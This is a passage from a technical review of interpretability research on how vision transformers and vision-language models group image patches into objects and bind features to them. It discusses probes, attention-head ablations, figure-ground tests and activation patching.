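The first term shrinks to 37 per cent of its value over every λ patches, and c is the probability that the formula approaches at long distances. For DINOv3 on COCO, λ is about 5.5 patches and c is about 0.43. Singal doesn't state a, but the measured probability for the closest pairs, 0.69, can be used instead. If that value holds at a distance of 2 patches, it is 0.26 above c. At 10 patches, e^(−8/5.5) ≈ 0.23 of this excess remains, or 0.06, so the formula predicts a probability of 0.49, which is 0.20 lower than at 2 patches. Beyond 15 patches, Singal measured 0.44.

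CLIP gave a similar curve, with λ about 7.6 and c about 0.42. But the size of the fall with distance depends heavily on the probe. In DINOv3, the fall from pairs less than 4 patches apart to pairs more than 15 apart was 0.19 with the bilinear probe and 0.44 with the small network. In DINOv2, the bilinear probe showed the largest fall of the three, also 0.44. Singal therefore attributes the existence of the fall to the networks, but not its size or any exact value of λ.

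The same-object signal may partly reflect how the probes were trained. Singal balanced the numbers of same-object and different-object training pairs but didn't balance them by distance, and in photographs nearby patches usually share an object while distant ones usually don't. Suppose that 80 per cent of the training pairs 2 patches apart are same-object pairs, but only 30 per cent of those 15 apart. A probe that could read only the patches' positions would learn to output 0.8 for the closer pairs and 0.3 for the farther ones. DINOv2's embeddings contain position, so a probe could learn this rule from them. Agreement between the three kinds of probe doesn't rule this out, because all three learned from the same kind of pairs. Singal lists position codes and the statistics of object masks among several possible causes, and proposes disturbing the positional information as the next experiment.

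The floor is also hard to interpret because Singal shows the curve for same-object pairs only. A probability of 0.43 means that the probe rates "different" as slightly more likely than "same" for distant patches of a single object. The probe can still distinguish the two cases if it gives, say, 0.20 to equally distant patches of two different objects, but not if it gives them 0.43 as well.

### Large objects and look-alike neighbours

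On same-object pairs, accuracy fell from 97.5 per cent for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6 per cent for objects of 64 patches or more. This drop is expected, because accuracy also falls with distance and large objects contain more distant pairs.

The low figure is compatible with Li and colleagues' reported 90.2 per cent, since their probe could have reached that score while missing more than a third of the same-object pairs. When patches are sampled at random, most same-object pairs come from large objects, because an object of 4 patches contains 6 pairs and one of 64 patches contains 2,016.

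Errors between objects of the same class matter more for telling two parked cars apart. Singal found that the probe correctly answered "different" less often for two objects of the same class than for two of different classes. At the layer with the widest gap, the difference was 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. The gap was still 12.6 points after matching the pairs for distance and 13.1 after matching them for size, so neither distance nor size explains it. On COCO, the size-matched gap was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 for objects of fewer than 24 patches. The probe is therefore particularly error-prone on a row of small, distant cars.

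Plain cosine similarity, with a tuned cut-off, had a gap of only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. Singal concludes that the probe reads out a relation that similarity misses, and that this relation partly follows class. That seems right, but the smaller gap doesn't make cosine similarity better at telling two cars apart. For example, if cosine similarity correctly rejected 75 per cent of different-class pairs and 70 per cent of same-class pairs, while the probe rejected 95 and 82 per cent, the probe would have the wider gap, 13 points against 5, but would be better on both kinds of pair.

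The gap's position in the network is harder to reconcile with earlier results. Li and colleagues saw two identical cars merge towards the end of DINOv2-Large and interpreted this as a shift from individual objects to classes. Singal found that the same-class gap in DINOv2 was widest halfway through the network (13.5 points) and narrowest at the last layer (4.0 points). The fitted floor, which Singal links to class, also fell from 0.53 to almost zero. Singal describes the change as a shift from meaning to geometry, which is the opposite direction to the shift Li and colleagues described.

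Singal rightly calls this part exploratory. It covers only four layers. At the last of these, λ is 15.7 patches, so about a third of the first term still remains at 17 patches, where the data become sparse, and the floor is an extrapolation. The gap can also narrow because the probe gets worse at separating different classes, and exact copies of a car in one picture may behave differently from ordinary pairs of cars. The two accounts can't both be right as general descriptions of DINOv2, but there isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

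### What similarity would predict anyway

Singal concedes that the drop in the same-object signal as patches get farther apart is close to expected. Patch features change smoothly across an image, so any probe that relies on similar features will join nearby patches more readily. This also explains why the signal is weaker on large objects, whose patches can be far apart.

The same goes for parts and wholes. Singal paired a patch on a part, such as a mug's handle, with a patch on the whole mug, and the probe grouped them as often as it grouped two patches of the mug. The handle is close to the mug and often has the same colour. If the annotators' mask of the mug included the handle, the training pairs also trained the probe to group the two. A probe trained on masks of parts might have separated them.

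Similarity accounts for less than half of the same-class gap and does not by itself explain why the floor is above chance. Singal bases the argument on these two findings. The gap is the better supported of the two, because it remained after matching for distance and size and appeared again in a second dataset.

Occlusion had no clear effect on the probe's accuracy once objects were matched for size. In the raw data, the probe did 8 to 10 points better on partly hidden objects. Singal attributes this to size, because partly hidden objects in ADE20K tend to be larger and more central, and matching for size shrank the difference to 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2. This explanation is puzzling because accuracy falls with size, so the larger hidden objects should have scored worse. The averages also don't show whether the probe joins the two ends of a car on either side of a lamp post,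 since many pairs on a partly hidden object lie within one visible piece.

### How MAE and the supervised network changed places

If the signal comes from training, it matters which kinds of training produce it, and Li and colleagues changed their answer. Their version of 28 October 2025 reported a strong signal in MAE and a weak one in the supervised network, and their revision of 21 January 2026 reported the opposite. The accuracies stayed the same but were assigned to different networks. New experiments would be unlikely to reproduce three numbers to the decimal, so the most likely explanation, inferred from the numbers alone, is that the first table had its labels on the wrong rows.

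The paper's broadest conclusion still holds, because it only requires that some network of the same general design lacks the signal. The apparent contrast, in which learning without labels helped and learning from labels didn't, no longer holds. The published text still includes a heading with the claim that binding emerges broadly across self-supervised networks, although MAE is self-supervised. A later copy of the conference's page has the new abstract, but the old one is still in circulation, so anyone citing the ranking should check which version it came from.

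But a labelling error would not fully resolve the conflict, because Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023) also placed MAE above supervised networks when they compared networks with people's judgements of whether two dots lie on one object. Several differences between the studies might explain the conflict.

Layer choice seems unlikely to explain why MAE did not outperform the supervised network. In Li and colleagues' layer-by-layer results, MAE stays near the baseline throughout and the supervised network changes little, so there is hardly any layer where MAE could outperform it. They compared the networks at their best layers, which were 13 per cent of the way through MAE and 39 per cent of the way through the supervised network, so a comparison of last layers would have missed both. Singal's finding that MAE was close to guessing is weaker evidence on this point because it comes from a single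 layer.

Size alone doesn't seem to explain the differences in accuracy either. The MAE and supervised networks in Li and colleagues' table are both the large version, yet their accuracy differs by 7.9 points. Among the four sizes of DINOv2, accuracy varies by only 3.5 points. We can only guess whether size matters as little for other kinds of training.

A probe can detect a weak signal and still not beat a baseline of 72.6 per cent, because answering "same" improves accuracy only when that answer is fairly likely to be right. Singal's balanced pairs remove this problem, and MAE still did little better than chance on them.

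The readout is a better candidate explanation. Adeli and colleagues used the similarity of patch features instead of training a quadratic probe. A supervised network might keep its grouping information in a few dimensions, which a trained probe can find but the many other dimensions obscure in a plain similarity score. That would explain why the network ranks low in one study and high in the other. It explains MAE less well. The dot product x·y is the quadratic score xᵀWy with W set to the identity matrix, so a well-trained quadratic probe should do at least as well. Cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of the two vectors, which no fixed W can do, so it might detect a signal that the probe misses if MAE's embeddings vary a lot in length. All of this is conjecture, but running both readouts on both networks, layer by layer and on the same patches, would test it.

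It is also possible that the findings don't conflict. Adeli and colleagues compared networks with people, whereas Li and colleagues compared them with annotators' masks. A network could resemble people's judgements, including their hesitations, without being the best at recovering masks.

So far, two studies with trained probes have found a weak same-object signal in MAE. The evidence for a strong signal in the supervised network comes from a single table, whose labels have already changed once.

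### What one object's patches reveal about another

*Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (Khajuria, Dias and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to doubt that result. The researchers tested nine networks, including a supervised vision transformer but not MAE, on 16,288 COCO photographs. Each photograph contained one of two primary objects, such as a cat or a dog, and one of several secondary objects, such as a chair, bench, couch or bed. The researchers balanced the combinations so that a probe couldn't infer the primary object from the secondary one.

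They averaged the embeddings of the patches on one object and trained a linear probe to name either that object or the other one. Writing A_sp for the accuracy with which the secondary object's patches reveal the primary object, and likewise for the other combinations, they define two measures:

M1 = A_ss  and  M2 = A_sp / A_pp

M1 is high if an object's patches identify that object, a property called binding. M2 is high if the couch's patches identify the animal almost as well as the animal's own patches do, which is called entanglement. In BLIP, a network trained on images and captions, patches in the last layer carry more information about both their own object and its neighbour than patches in the first. M1 rose from 0.61 in the first layer to 0.81 in the last, and M2 rose from 0.56 / 0.73 ≈ 0.77 to 0.85 / 0.92 ≈ 0.92.

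Location in the image mattered least in the supervised network. In its last layer, the primary object could be identified from a random patch of that object 88 per cent of the time, and from a random patch anywhere in the photograph 84 per cent of the time. Khajuria and colleagues suggest that training a network to name one object per image does little to make it keep the other objects separate.

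This is consistent with the 84.2 per cent that the same-object probe reached on a supervised network. A patch of road can carry the information that a car is present and still differ from the car's patches in ways that a quadratic probe detects. One limitation of the measures is that M2 can't approach zero, because guessing between two animals is right half the time. Even perfectly separate objects would give BLIP a value of about 0.5 / 0.92 ≈ 0.54. Another is that both measures concern which class of object a patch reveals, so two cars in one photograph would score as a single well-bound "car".

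### Angles between concepts

*The Binding Problem in Vision Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025 workshop) instead proposes measuring binding from the geometry of the embeddings. Its binding score is based on the principal angles between concept subspaces, the sets of directions in which a network represents each concept. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions at right angles to the first pair. For the floor and a wall of a room, the first angle is 0 degrees, because they share the line where they meet, and the second is 90 degrees.

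Small angles between two concepts' subspaces mean that the concepts share directions. For single features, this doesn't show binding, because a network that only lists features doesn't encode which colour belongs to which shape, whatever the angles. Angles can be evidence about binding only if some of the subspaces represent combinations, such as "blue circle".

The researchers check the score against linear and nonlinear probes. They also add a dataset of image pairs in which both images contain the same features but combine them into different objects. However, they study how features are linked, so a good score wouldn't show that a network separates two objects with the same features, such as two blue circles.

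*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) found almost no correlation across 21 vision networks between standard geometric statistics and how well a network binds features in combination. One such statistic is isotropy, which measures how evenly the embeddings spread over all directions. A measure based on the Jacobian, the table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly, predicted binding much better. This is a reason for caution about geometric scores, and it makes checking the subspace score against probes essential. It doesn't refute the subspace score, because isotropy describes all the embeddings together, while principal angles compare particular concepts.

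### Controls for a same-object probe

Khajuria and colleagues used linear probes because a more complex probe may learn the relationship itself instead of finding it in the network. A weighted sum of two patch embeddings can't express "same object", so testing pairs of patches requires a more complex probe and other controls to check whether the probe learned the relationship itself.

The most direct control is to match pairs by distance and class. For every two patches of one car that are 6 patches apart, the test should include two patches of different cars that are also 6 apart. The training pairs should be matched in the same way. The probe then can't use distance or class to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. Errors on same-object and different-object pairs should be reported separately, because a probe that always answers "same" scores 100 per cent on same-object pairs.

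A similarity baseline with a tuned cut-off shows how much of the result can be obtained without a trained probe. It can't show how much a trained probe would extract from the layout of objects alone, so a control task is better for that. One version would lay the masks from a different photograph over each image and train a new probe on these false objects. The borrowed masks have realistic sizes and shapes, and neighbouring patches still mostly share a mask, but the masks are unrelated to the image's content. If the probe reached 80 per cent with the borrowed masks and 90 per cent with the true ones, only the 10-point difference would be evidence about objects.

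To rank two networks, the probe also has to be run at several layers, because the order can change with depth. A quarter of the way through the network, Singal's same-class gap is 6.7 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3, so DINOv3 seems more prone to confusing objects of the same class. Halfway through, the order reverses, with gaps of 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 6.4 in DINOv3.

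## Attention heads that build groups

Same-object probes show that patch embeddings contain information about grouping, but they do not show which part of the network puts it there. In a vision transformer, the attention heads are the obvious candidates.

An attention head moves information between patches, and each layer has several heads. As in Mask2Former, a head weights values by the dot products of queries and keys, but here every patch has its own query, key and value. For each patch's query, the head adds the weighted average of the values to that patch's embedding.

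Heads are natural units to test because only they pass information between patches. Each head also adds its output separately, so a researcher can remove one and leave the others running. The common "base" vision transformer has 12 layers of 12 heads, few enough to examine all 144 one by one.

### Grouping by similarity

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argued in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* that the name "attention" is misleading. The dot product gives the highest scores to patches with similar features, so each patch draws most heavily on the patches that resemble it. This makes similar patches more alike, which amounts to grouping by similarity.

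They tested this on images with four rows of simple figures, in which alternate rows differed in one feature, such as hue or size. For each channel of a layer's attention output, they compared the average activity on the two sets of rows, A₁ and A₂:

grouping index = |A₁ − A₂| / (A₁ + A₂)

If a channel averages 0.6 on the red rows and 0.4 on the blue ones, the index is 0.2. In a base-sized transformer, the mean index was above 0.2 for every feature in every layer, and for hue it exceeded 0.6 in the first layer. This is weaker evidence of grouping than it looks, because the index can't be negative and any difference between the rows raises it. A channel that only responds to red would score highly without grouping anything. Mehrani and Tsotsos also found that activity on figures and background became more alike in later layers.

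The dot product doesn't have to favour similar patches, because queries and keys come from different learned matrices. Suppose the query matrix leaves an embedding unchanged and the key matrix swaps its two entries. A patch with the embedding (1, 0) then scores 0 with an identical patch and 1 with a patch whose embedding is (0, 1). Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, analysed the product of the two matrices and found that in many transformers, especially those trained to classify images, early layers attend more to similar patches. They add that attending to dissimilar patches can supply useful context.

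A head that groups by similarity alone would also link the matching doors of two identical cars.

### From within objects to between them

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, looked for heads whose attention stays inside one object. They trained existing networks further to decide whether two coloured shapes in an image match in both form and colour. For each head, they measured how much of the attention from an object's patches went to patches outside that object, so a score near 0 means that the head keeps its attention within objects.

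In CLIP, attention within objects peaked at layer 3 and attention between the two objects peaked at layer 6. After that, nearly all the attention from object patches went to the background, where the network may store intermediate results. DINOv2 and a network trained on ImageNet labels showed a similar sequence. A network trained from scratch on the task had almost no within-object heads and reached only 76.5 per cent accuracy on test images.

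Interventions support the idea that the early layers prepare each object for comparison. The researchers copied the part of an object's embedding that encodes colour from one image into another, so that two shapes of different colours should match. This changed the network's answer as expected in early layers but no longer worked from layer 5 on, presumably because the network had already used the colour information.

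They also trained new networks with a penalty that pushed attention to stay within objects first and move between them later. Accuracy rose from 76.5 to 93.9 per cent. A different penalty, which made the network store shape and colour separately, raised it to 94.6 per cent without prescribing any order of attention. Attending within objects first therefore helps on this task but isn't necessary for it.

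These experiments don't show how a head keeps its attention inside an object. In the version of CLIP with small patches, each object filled a block of exactly four patches, so a head that attends to adjacent patches would count as a within-object head even if it had no information about objects.

### Heads that follow a contour

In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) designed images to isolate one cue, continuity. Each image contains two identical blobs of the same colour on a plain background, so a model can't use similarity to tell them apart. The gap between the blobs is only 5 to 12 pixels, less than the width of a patch, which makes proximity less useful too.

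The researchers trained the quadratic probe to decide whether two patches lie on the same blob. They then broke up the blobs' outlines in two sets of images. In one, they rotated each blob patch in place by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the other, they shuffled each blob's patches among the positions the blob occupied. Both changes preserve the contents of the patches and the area each blob covers.

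Across seven networks, the probe's best accuracy was 90.4 to 99.0 per cent on whole blobs and 81.3 to 87.3 per cent on scrambled ones. Depending on the network, the probe was 6.1 to 11.9 points more accurate on whole blobs than on scrambled ones. With thin open curves in place of blobs, the difference was 9.4 to 16.6 points.

Continuity therefore seems to contribute, but most of the signal remains without it. Scores on the scrambled images are far above the 50.1 per cent that always giving the more common answer would achieve. The signal remains partly because the blobs are filled with a single colour. Rotating a patch from a blob's interior changes nothing, so the rotated images still contain two solid regions with damaged edges. The probe can also use the distance between two patches, although the narrow gap makes this less reliable.

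Part of the difference might also come from how the researchers trained the probes. The main text describes a probe trained only on whole blobs and then tested on scrambled ones, which could lower its accuracy whatever cue it uses. The appendix refers to "Scrambled binding probes", which suggests that the researchers trained separate probes on scrambled blobs. That would remove this problem.

MAE scored highest on whole blobs, at 99.0 per cent, although two earlier studies found almost no same-object signal in MAE on photographs. Two flat shapes on a plain background are much easier to separate than the contents of a street scene, and the networks also differed in size. Still, the result shows that learning to reconstruct hidden patches can produce some grouping information.

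To find the responsible heads, Tartaglini and Lepori used images of a single blob. They chose a patch on its edge and slid the contents of that patch step by step, so that the outline lined up with the neighbouring patches at one step and was broken at the others. At each step, they measured the greatest attention that the patch received from the neighbours on the same outline. They then repeated the measurement with the patch rotated by a quarter turn and divided:

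sensitivity index = attention to the patch / attention to the same patch rotated

If a head gives the aligned patch a weight of 0.40 and the rotated one 0.05, the index is 8. Both patches contain the same pixels in the same place, so neither colour nor distance can explain the difference. In the most sensitive heads, the index peaked when the outline was aligned and fell as the patch moved away.

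However, a ratio can exaggerate a head's importance. Weights of 0.008 and 0.001 also give an index of 8, although that head would move almost no information along the outline. The researchers also raised every index below 1 to 1, so a head that responds more strongly to broken outlines looks neutral.

Most of the sensitive heads were in the first four layers. Untrained networks had an index of 1 everywhere except in the first layer, so high values in that layer may reflect the raw pixels rather than learning. To check that the heads weren't specific to blobs, the researchers measured all 144 heads of each network again on curves and on photographs of objects. Across pairs of these collections, the heads' scores had an average correlation of 0.664. A correlation of that size means that scores on one collection account for about 44 per cent of the variation in scores on another. The same heads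 therefore tend to respond to continuity in both drawings and photographs, but the match is far from perfect.

### Removing the heads

A head that responds to continuity might still have no effect on grouping. To test for an effect, Tartaglini and Lepori took the five most sensitive heads before the layer they were probing and replaced each head's output with its average output. This technique, called mean ablation, removes the head's information about a particular image while keeping the input to later layers at its usual level.

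Removing heads can damage the network in general, so they subtracted the drop in the probe's accuracy on scrambled images from the drop on whole ones. If accuracy falls by 10 points on whole blobs and by 4 on scrambled blobs, the selectivity is 6 points. In every network, they found at least one layer where removing the heads lowered accuracy more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones.

They also repeated the ablation with 20 random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the original set. The experiment that shuffled the binding part of DINOv2's embeddings lacked this kind of control. The continuity heads were often, but not always, more selective than the random sets. According to the appendix, they were typically more selective "at least for 1 layer per model".

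Success at one layer per model is weak evidence. The researchers plot the middle half of the random results for comparison, and a random set would land above that range a quarter of the time. If the results at a dozen layers were independent, a set of heads with no special role would land above it at least once in well over 90 per cent of cases. The true figure is lower because the same heads are often missing at several layers, so the results aren't independent. However, many networks have more than five heads that respond to continuity, so some of the random sets probably included a few, which makes the test stricter. Tartaglini and Lepori call the ablation results "positive, but somewhat preliminary".

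The sensitivity index is the stronger part of the study. It identifies heads that respond to an unbroken outline, using a closely matched control. It is less certain how much these heads contribute to grouping. The ablations measure that contribution only through the probe, so they can't show whether the network itself uses it.

### One head and a missing notch

*Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2026) instead measured the output of BEiT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden patches. For each hidden patch, BEiT chooses a visual token from a fixed list, called a codebook, so its choices are easy to compare.

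The images were 10,000 black darts on white, each a triangle with a notch cut into one side. The researchers hid the patches covering the notch and had BEiT fill them in. BEiT usually filled them with black, which made the dart a convex triangle, instead of restoring the white notch.

To trace this preference, they used logit attribution. The final embedding of a hidden patch is the sum of contributions from all the heads and other components, so each contribution can be compared with the codebook separately. If o is a head's output, the calculation is

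attribution = o · (vector for black tokens) − o · (vector for white tokens)

With simplified vectors of (1, 0) for black and (0, 1) for white, an output of (0.4, 0.1) has an attribution of 0.3. The positive sign means the head favours the triangle.

The running total stayed near zero through most of the network and moved clearly towards black only in the last layer, with large differences between images. Late heads contributed in both directions, and one in layer 9 consistently favoured the notch. Head 9 in layer 0, the first layer, stood out among the early heads for its small but consistent contribution towards the triangle.

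Attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the output. A head in layer 0 also changes what every later layer receives, and that indirect effect could be much larger than the direct one or opposite to it. Arnold and Gröbner therefore used activation scaling, an intervention that multiplies a head's output by a chosen number. BEiT's predictions were closer to the triangle at the normal value of 1, but moved closer to the dart at 0.3, where the example reconstruction contained the notch.

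This shows that the output depends on the head, but not that the head's function is to favour convex shapes. Weakening a unit in the first layer disrupts all the later layers, and a disrupted network might fill any gap with white, the background colour. Hiding part of a solid triangle would separate the two explanations. If BEiT still filled the gap with black at 0.3, the head would seem to matter specifically for the notch.

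Scaling comparable heads would be an equally important control. In a footnote, the researchers say they tried several candidate heads, each with multipliers from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, but they report results only for this one. If scaling most other heads in layer 0 had the same effect, there would be little reason to call this one a convexity head.

The paper presents the triangle as a case of a general preference overriding visible boundaries, yet it also describes the hidden region as equally compatible with both completions. If the hidden patches include the edges of the notch, few visible boundaries are left to override, and a triangle is a sensible guess.

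Arnold and Gröbner acknowledge that they tested one network on synthetic shapes. Their result is evidence that grouping heads exist in BEiT for darts, which is too little to support their broader statement that identifiable heads govern visual organisation in transformers.

### Shape cues in 25 encoders

A much larger study, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), helps show whether other networks share the preference for convex regions. It tests 25 networks on figure-ground organisation, the division of an image into a foreground object and its background. The researchers trained a linear probe on photographs with one main object to classify each patch as figure or ground. They then applied it, without further training, to artificial images in which they controlled the available cues. If the probe had learned to rely on texture, it should fail when every texture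 is random.

Each artificial test isolates something different:

- **Random textures:** the outlines of the photographs, with each region filled with a random texture or colour.
- **Surroundedness:** a random shape with background on all sides.
- **Convexity:** two regions separated by a curved line, so that one bulges into the other.
- **Parallelism:** stripes of constant width.
- **Symmetry:** columns with mirror-image edges beside columns without them.

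The table compares the probes with simple rules, such as always choosing the region of a typical size or position. The last column shows the best result from a new probe trained directly on the artificial images.

| Test (accuracy in per cent) | Range over 25 networks | Best simple rule | Best probe trained on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 95.8–98.2 | 92.4 | – |
| Random textures | 85.8–98.6 | 94.4 | 99.7 |
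| Surroundedness | 78.7–98.6 | 72.1 | 99.9 |
| Convexity | 55.5–73.0 | 55.0 | 97.7 |
| Parallelism | 49.8–65.2 | 62.7 | 91.8 |
| Symmetry | 50.1–56.7 | 52.3 | 81.8 |

The high scores on random textures are weaker evidence than they appear, because a rule that receives the true regions and picks one by area is right 94.4 per cent of the time, and nine of the 25 networks score lower. The test of surroundedness is more convincing, because the researchers chose the sizes and positions so that such rules would fail, and every network did better than those rules.

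Convexity has a modest effect. The two versions of BEiT scored 63.2 and 65.9 per cent and the highest-scoring network scored 73.0, compared with 55.0 for the best simple rule. The preference that Arnold and Gröbner studied therefore isn't unique to BEiT. The study included no interventions, so it can't show whether an early head produces the preference in the other networks.

The last two columns compare what a network encodes with what its figure-ground signal uses. A probe trained on the symmetric columns picks them out with up to 81.8 per cent accuracy, so the embeddings encode symmetry. But the probe trained on photographs scores near 50 per cent on the same images, which suggests that symmetry plays little part in what these networks mark as foreground.

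Figure-ground organisation is also a coarser task than separating instances, since two parked cars would both count as figure.

### Different heads for different cues

If one set of heads did most of the grouping, the heads that matter for one cue should also matter for others. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, examined this in MAE's decoder, the part that reconstructs hidden patches. They copied activity between runs to find heads that affect contour completion. Removing those heads weakened completion on contours they hadn't used in the search. They also removed heads one at a time while the network completed contours, symmetric patterns and Kanizsa squares, in which notched discs suggest a square with no drawn edges.

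The ranking of the heads changed from task to task, which is evidence against a single set of heads that handles all grouping. The ranking also changed with the measure of completion, so some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. These heads are in MAE's decoder, which users normally discard after training, so they can't be the source of the grouping information that probes find in the encoder.

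Heads that pick out whole objects also seem to be later in the network than those that follow contours. Rawlekar and colleagues clustered all of DINO's heads by which patches each head treats as similar. The cluster they identified as object-centred included many heads in layers 8 to 10 and eight of the 12 heads in the last layer. Using only the heads in this cluster improved TokenCut's success at locating objects by 3.6 to 12.4 points.

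It is a less reliable guide to where grouping happens, because the researchers chose the cluster with the most heads in the last layer, which favours late heads. It is still plausible that early heads link neighbouring pieces of an outline and later heads combine them into objects, but no one has yet shown this by removing the early heads and checking whether the later ones stop highlighting objects.

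## How vision-language models attach features to the right object

If a user asks for the colour of the square in an image of a red square and a blue circle, a model that answers "blue" has made a binding error. Detecting the right colours and shapes isn't enough, because the model must also match each colour to its shape. The same-object signal in a vision transformer's patch embeddings can help only if the part of the model that produces the answer uses it.

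Vision-language models connect images with text in two main ways. CLIP turns the whole image into one vector and a caption into another, then compares the two. Models that answer questions, such as Qwen2-VL, keep many vectors for different parts of the image. A vision encoder computes these vectors, and a small network converts them into image tokens, which have the same format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image tokens together with the question.

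### One vector for the whole scene

CLIP often confuses the captions "a red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle" when matching them to an image. Yet a probe trained only on CLIP's image vectors can name the objects correctly, and so can one trained only on its text vectors. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, ICML 2026) tries to explain this mismatch.

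The simplest code for a scene adds up the codes of its features. If red is 2, blue is 3, square is 5 and circle is 7, a red square and a blue circle add up to 17, but so do a blue square and a red circle. CLIP's embeddings come close to such a sum. Uselis and colleagues also estimated a vector for each whole object, such as "red square", by averaging the embeddings of scenes that contain it. On one collection of computer-generated scenes, adding the two objects' vectors accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in the image embeddings, while adding the vectors of single features accounted for 71 per cent.

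The object vectors contain the pairings. When the researchers subtracted the feature vectors from the image embeddings and trained new probes on the remainder, accuracy at naming single features fell from 94 to 5 per cent, while accuracy at naming whole objects fell only from 96 to 85 per cent. Subtracting the object vectors reduced whole-object accuracy to 1 per cent, while subtracting the vectors of the wrong objects left it at 92 per cent.

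To see why the two encoders disagree, Uselis and colleagues studied CLIP's binding function, the rule that turns a list of objects into an embedding. They trained small networks to predict the embedding from the list and tested them on feature combinations left out of training. When training covered more than 30 per cent of the possible objects, the predictions identified single features with over 80 per cent accuracy. For image embeddings, accuracy on whole objects never exceeded 20 per cent. CLIP's vector for a red square is therefore hard to predict from its vectors for other red things and other squares. If each encoder has its own special vector for every combination, the two may disagree on combinations that were rare in training.

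Uselis and colleagues say that this complexity "likely" prevents the encoders from learning a shared rule. Their evidence is indirect, because they didn't vary the complexity of CLIP's rule to see whether matching improved. Another possible reason is that CLIP's training seldom compares captions that differ only in which colour goes with which shape, so it does little to make the encoders represent those pairings in the same way.

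However, a single vector can be enough to record which features belong to which object. The researchers trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes, which in the main experiments were lists of symbols instead of pixels. With 125,000 possible objects, increasing the share seen in training from 30 to 40 per cent raised recognition of unseen objects from below chance to nearly perfect. The successful encoders' embeddings fit a rule that multiplies features as well as adding them. In the number example, a simple rule of this kind gives 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31 for the red square and blue circle, but 3 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 29 for a blue square and red circle.

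### Binding IDs in text

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that language models mark which words belong together by adding vectors called binding IDs to the words' embeddings, as Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) recount in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*. Suppose a model reads that box A contains an apple and box B contains a banana. It adds one vector to its embeddings of "box A" and "apple", and a different vector to those of "box B" and "banana". These vectors play much the same role as instance numbers in a segmented photograph, since they don't describe the boxes or the fruit. Changing them causes predictable binding errors, such as the model answering that box A contains the banana.

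### First the position, then the features

Assouel and colleagues looked for a similar mechanism in Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed the model six coloured shapes and a caption describing five of them, and the model had to describe the sixth. At each layer, they took the vector at the caption's last word, where the model produces its answer, and plotted it along the two directions in which such vectors varied most.

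The vectors clustered by the missing object's position around layers 19 and 20, and by its colour and shape from about layer 23 onward. The model seemed to locate the object first and then use that position to retrieve its features, but the plots can't show whether it actually does this.

### Patching one image's activity into another

Activation patching tests this by copying activity from one run of the model into another. Assouel and colleagues did it for each attention head:

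1. Run the model on a first image and record its preference for each possible answer.
2. Run it on a second image that differs in one respect, and store the head's output at the last word of the prompt.
3. Run it on the first image again, replacing the head's output with the stored one.
4. Check whether the answer has shifted as predicted.

In the example below, the prompt for both images is "This is an image with a red square and a", and the correct next word for the first image is "blue".

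| | Condition 1: positions swapped | Condition 2: features changed |
|---|---|---|
| First image | Red square left, blue circle right | Red square left, blue circle right |
| Second image | Blue circle left, red square right | Red square left, green triangle right |
| Prediction if the head carries the object's position | "red" | "blue" |
| Prediction if the head carries the object's features | "blue" | "green" |

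Condition 1 can distinguish heads that carry position from heads that carry colour because the correct answer is "blue" for both images. If a head carries the missing object's position, patching it from the second image transfers "left". Later layers then read the colour on the left of the first image, which is red. If the head carries the colour itself, patching transfers "blue" and changes nothing. Condition 2 instead keeps the missing object in the same place and changes its features.

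The researchers measured the shift with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words. For condition 1, the measure is

score = (red − blue, after patching) − (red − blue, before patching)

If "red" and "blue" have logits of 4 and 9 before patching and 8 and 5 afterwards, the score is (8 − 5) − (4 − 9) = 8. A head with no effect scores 0. With scores averaged over 50 samples per condition, position ID heads appeared mainly in layers 18 to 21 and feature retrieval heads mainly in layers 21 to 27. The feature retrieval heads attended mostly to the patches of the object the model was about to describe. The position ID heads attended mostly to the words for the previous object, which the model needs in order to avoid describing the same object twice.

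The revised paper, *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), extends the analysis to seven models and adds an earlier stage. Attention heads in layers 12 to 16 of Qwen2-VL match the words "red square" to patches in the image and retrieve that object's position. The next heads can select the position of an object that the caption hasn't mentioned.

### Redirecting the answer

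If the feature retrieval heads find an object by its position, changing the position information in its patches should redirect them. To test this, Assouel and colleagues edited the keys that the heads match with their queries. They used images of four objects in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of one shape. For two places A and B, they averaged the difference between the keys over many images:

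D = average of (key at B − key at A)

They then added D to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B.

Suppose the red square on the left has the key (2.5, 0.4), the blue circle on the right has the key (0.3, 2.8), and D is (−2, 3). The edit adds D to the square's key and subtracts it from the circle's, which changes the keys to (0.5, 3.4) and (2.3, −0.2). A query for the left, (1, 0), scores 2.5 with the square and 0.3 with the circle before the edit, and 0.5 with the square and 2.3 with the circle after it. The head therefore takes its information mostly from the circle, and the model answers "blue" when asked for the colour of the square.

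In layers 21 to 28, the edit redirected the answer in 93 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of places. It worked much less well in earlier layers, and also when the researchers applied it to all layers at once, even though that included layers 21 to 28. Perhaps the changes in earlier layers disturbed the model's computation of the position.

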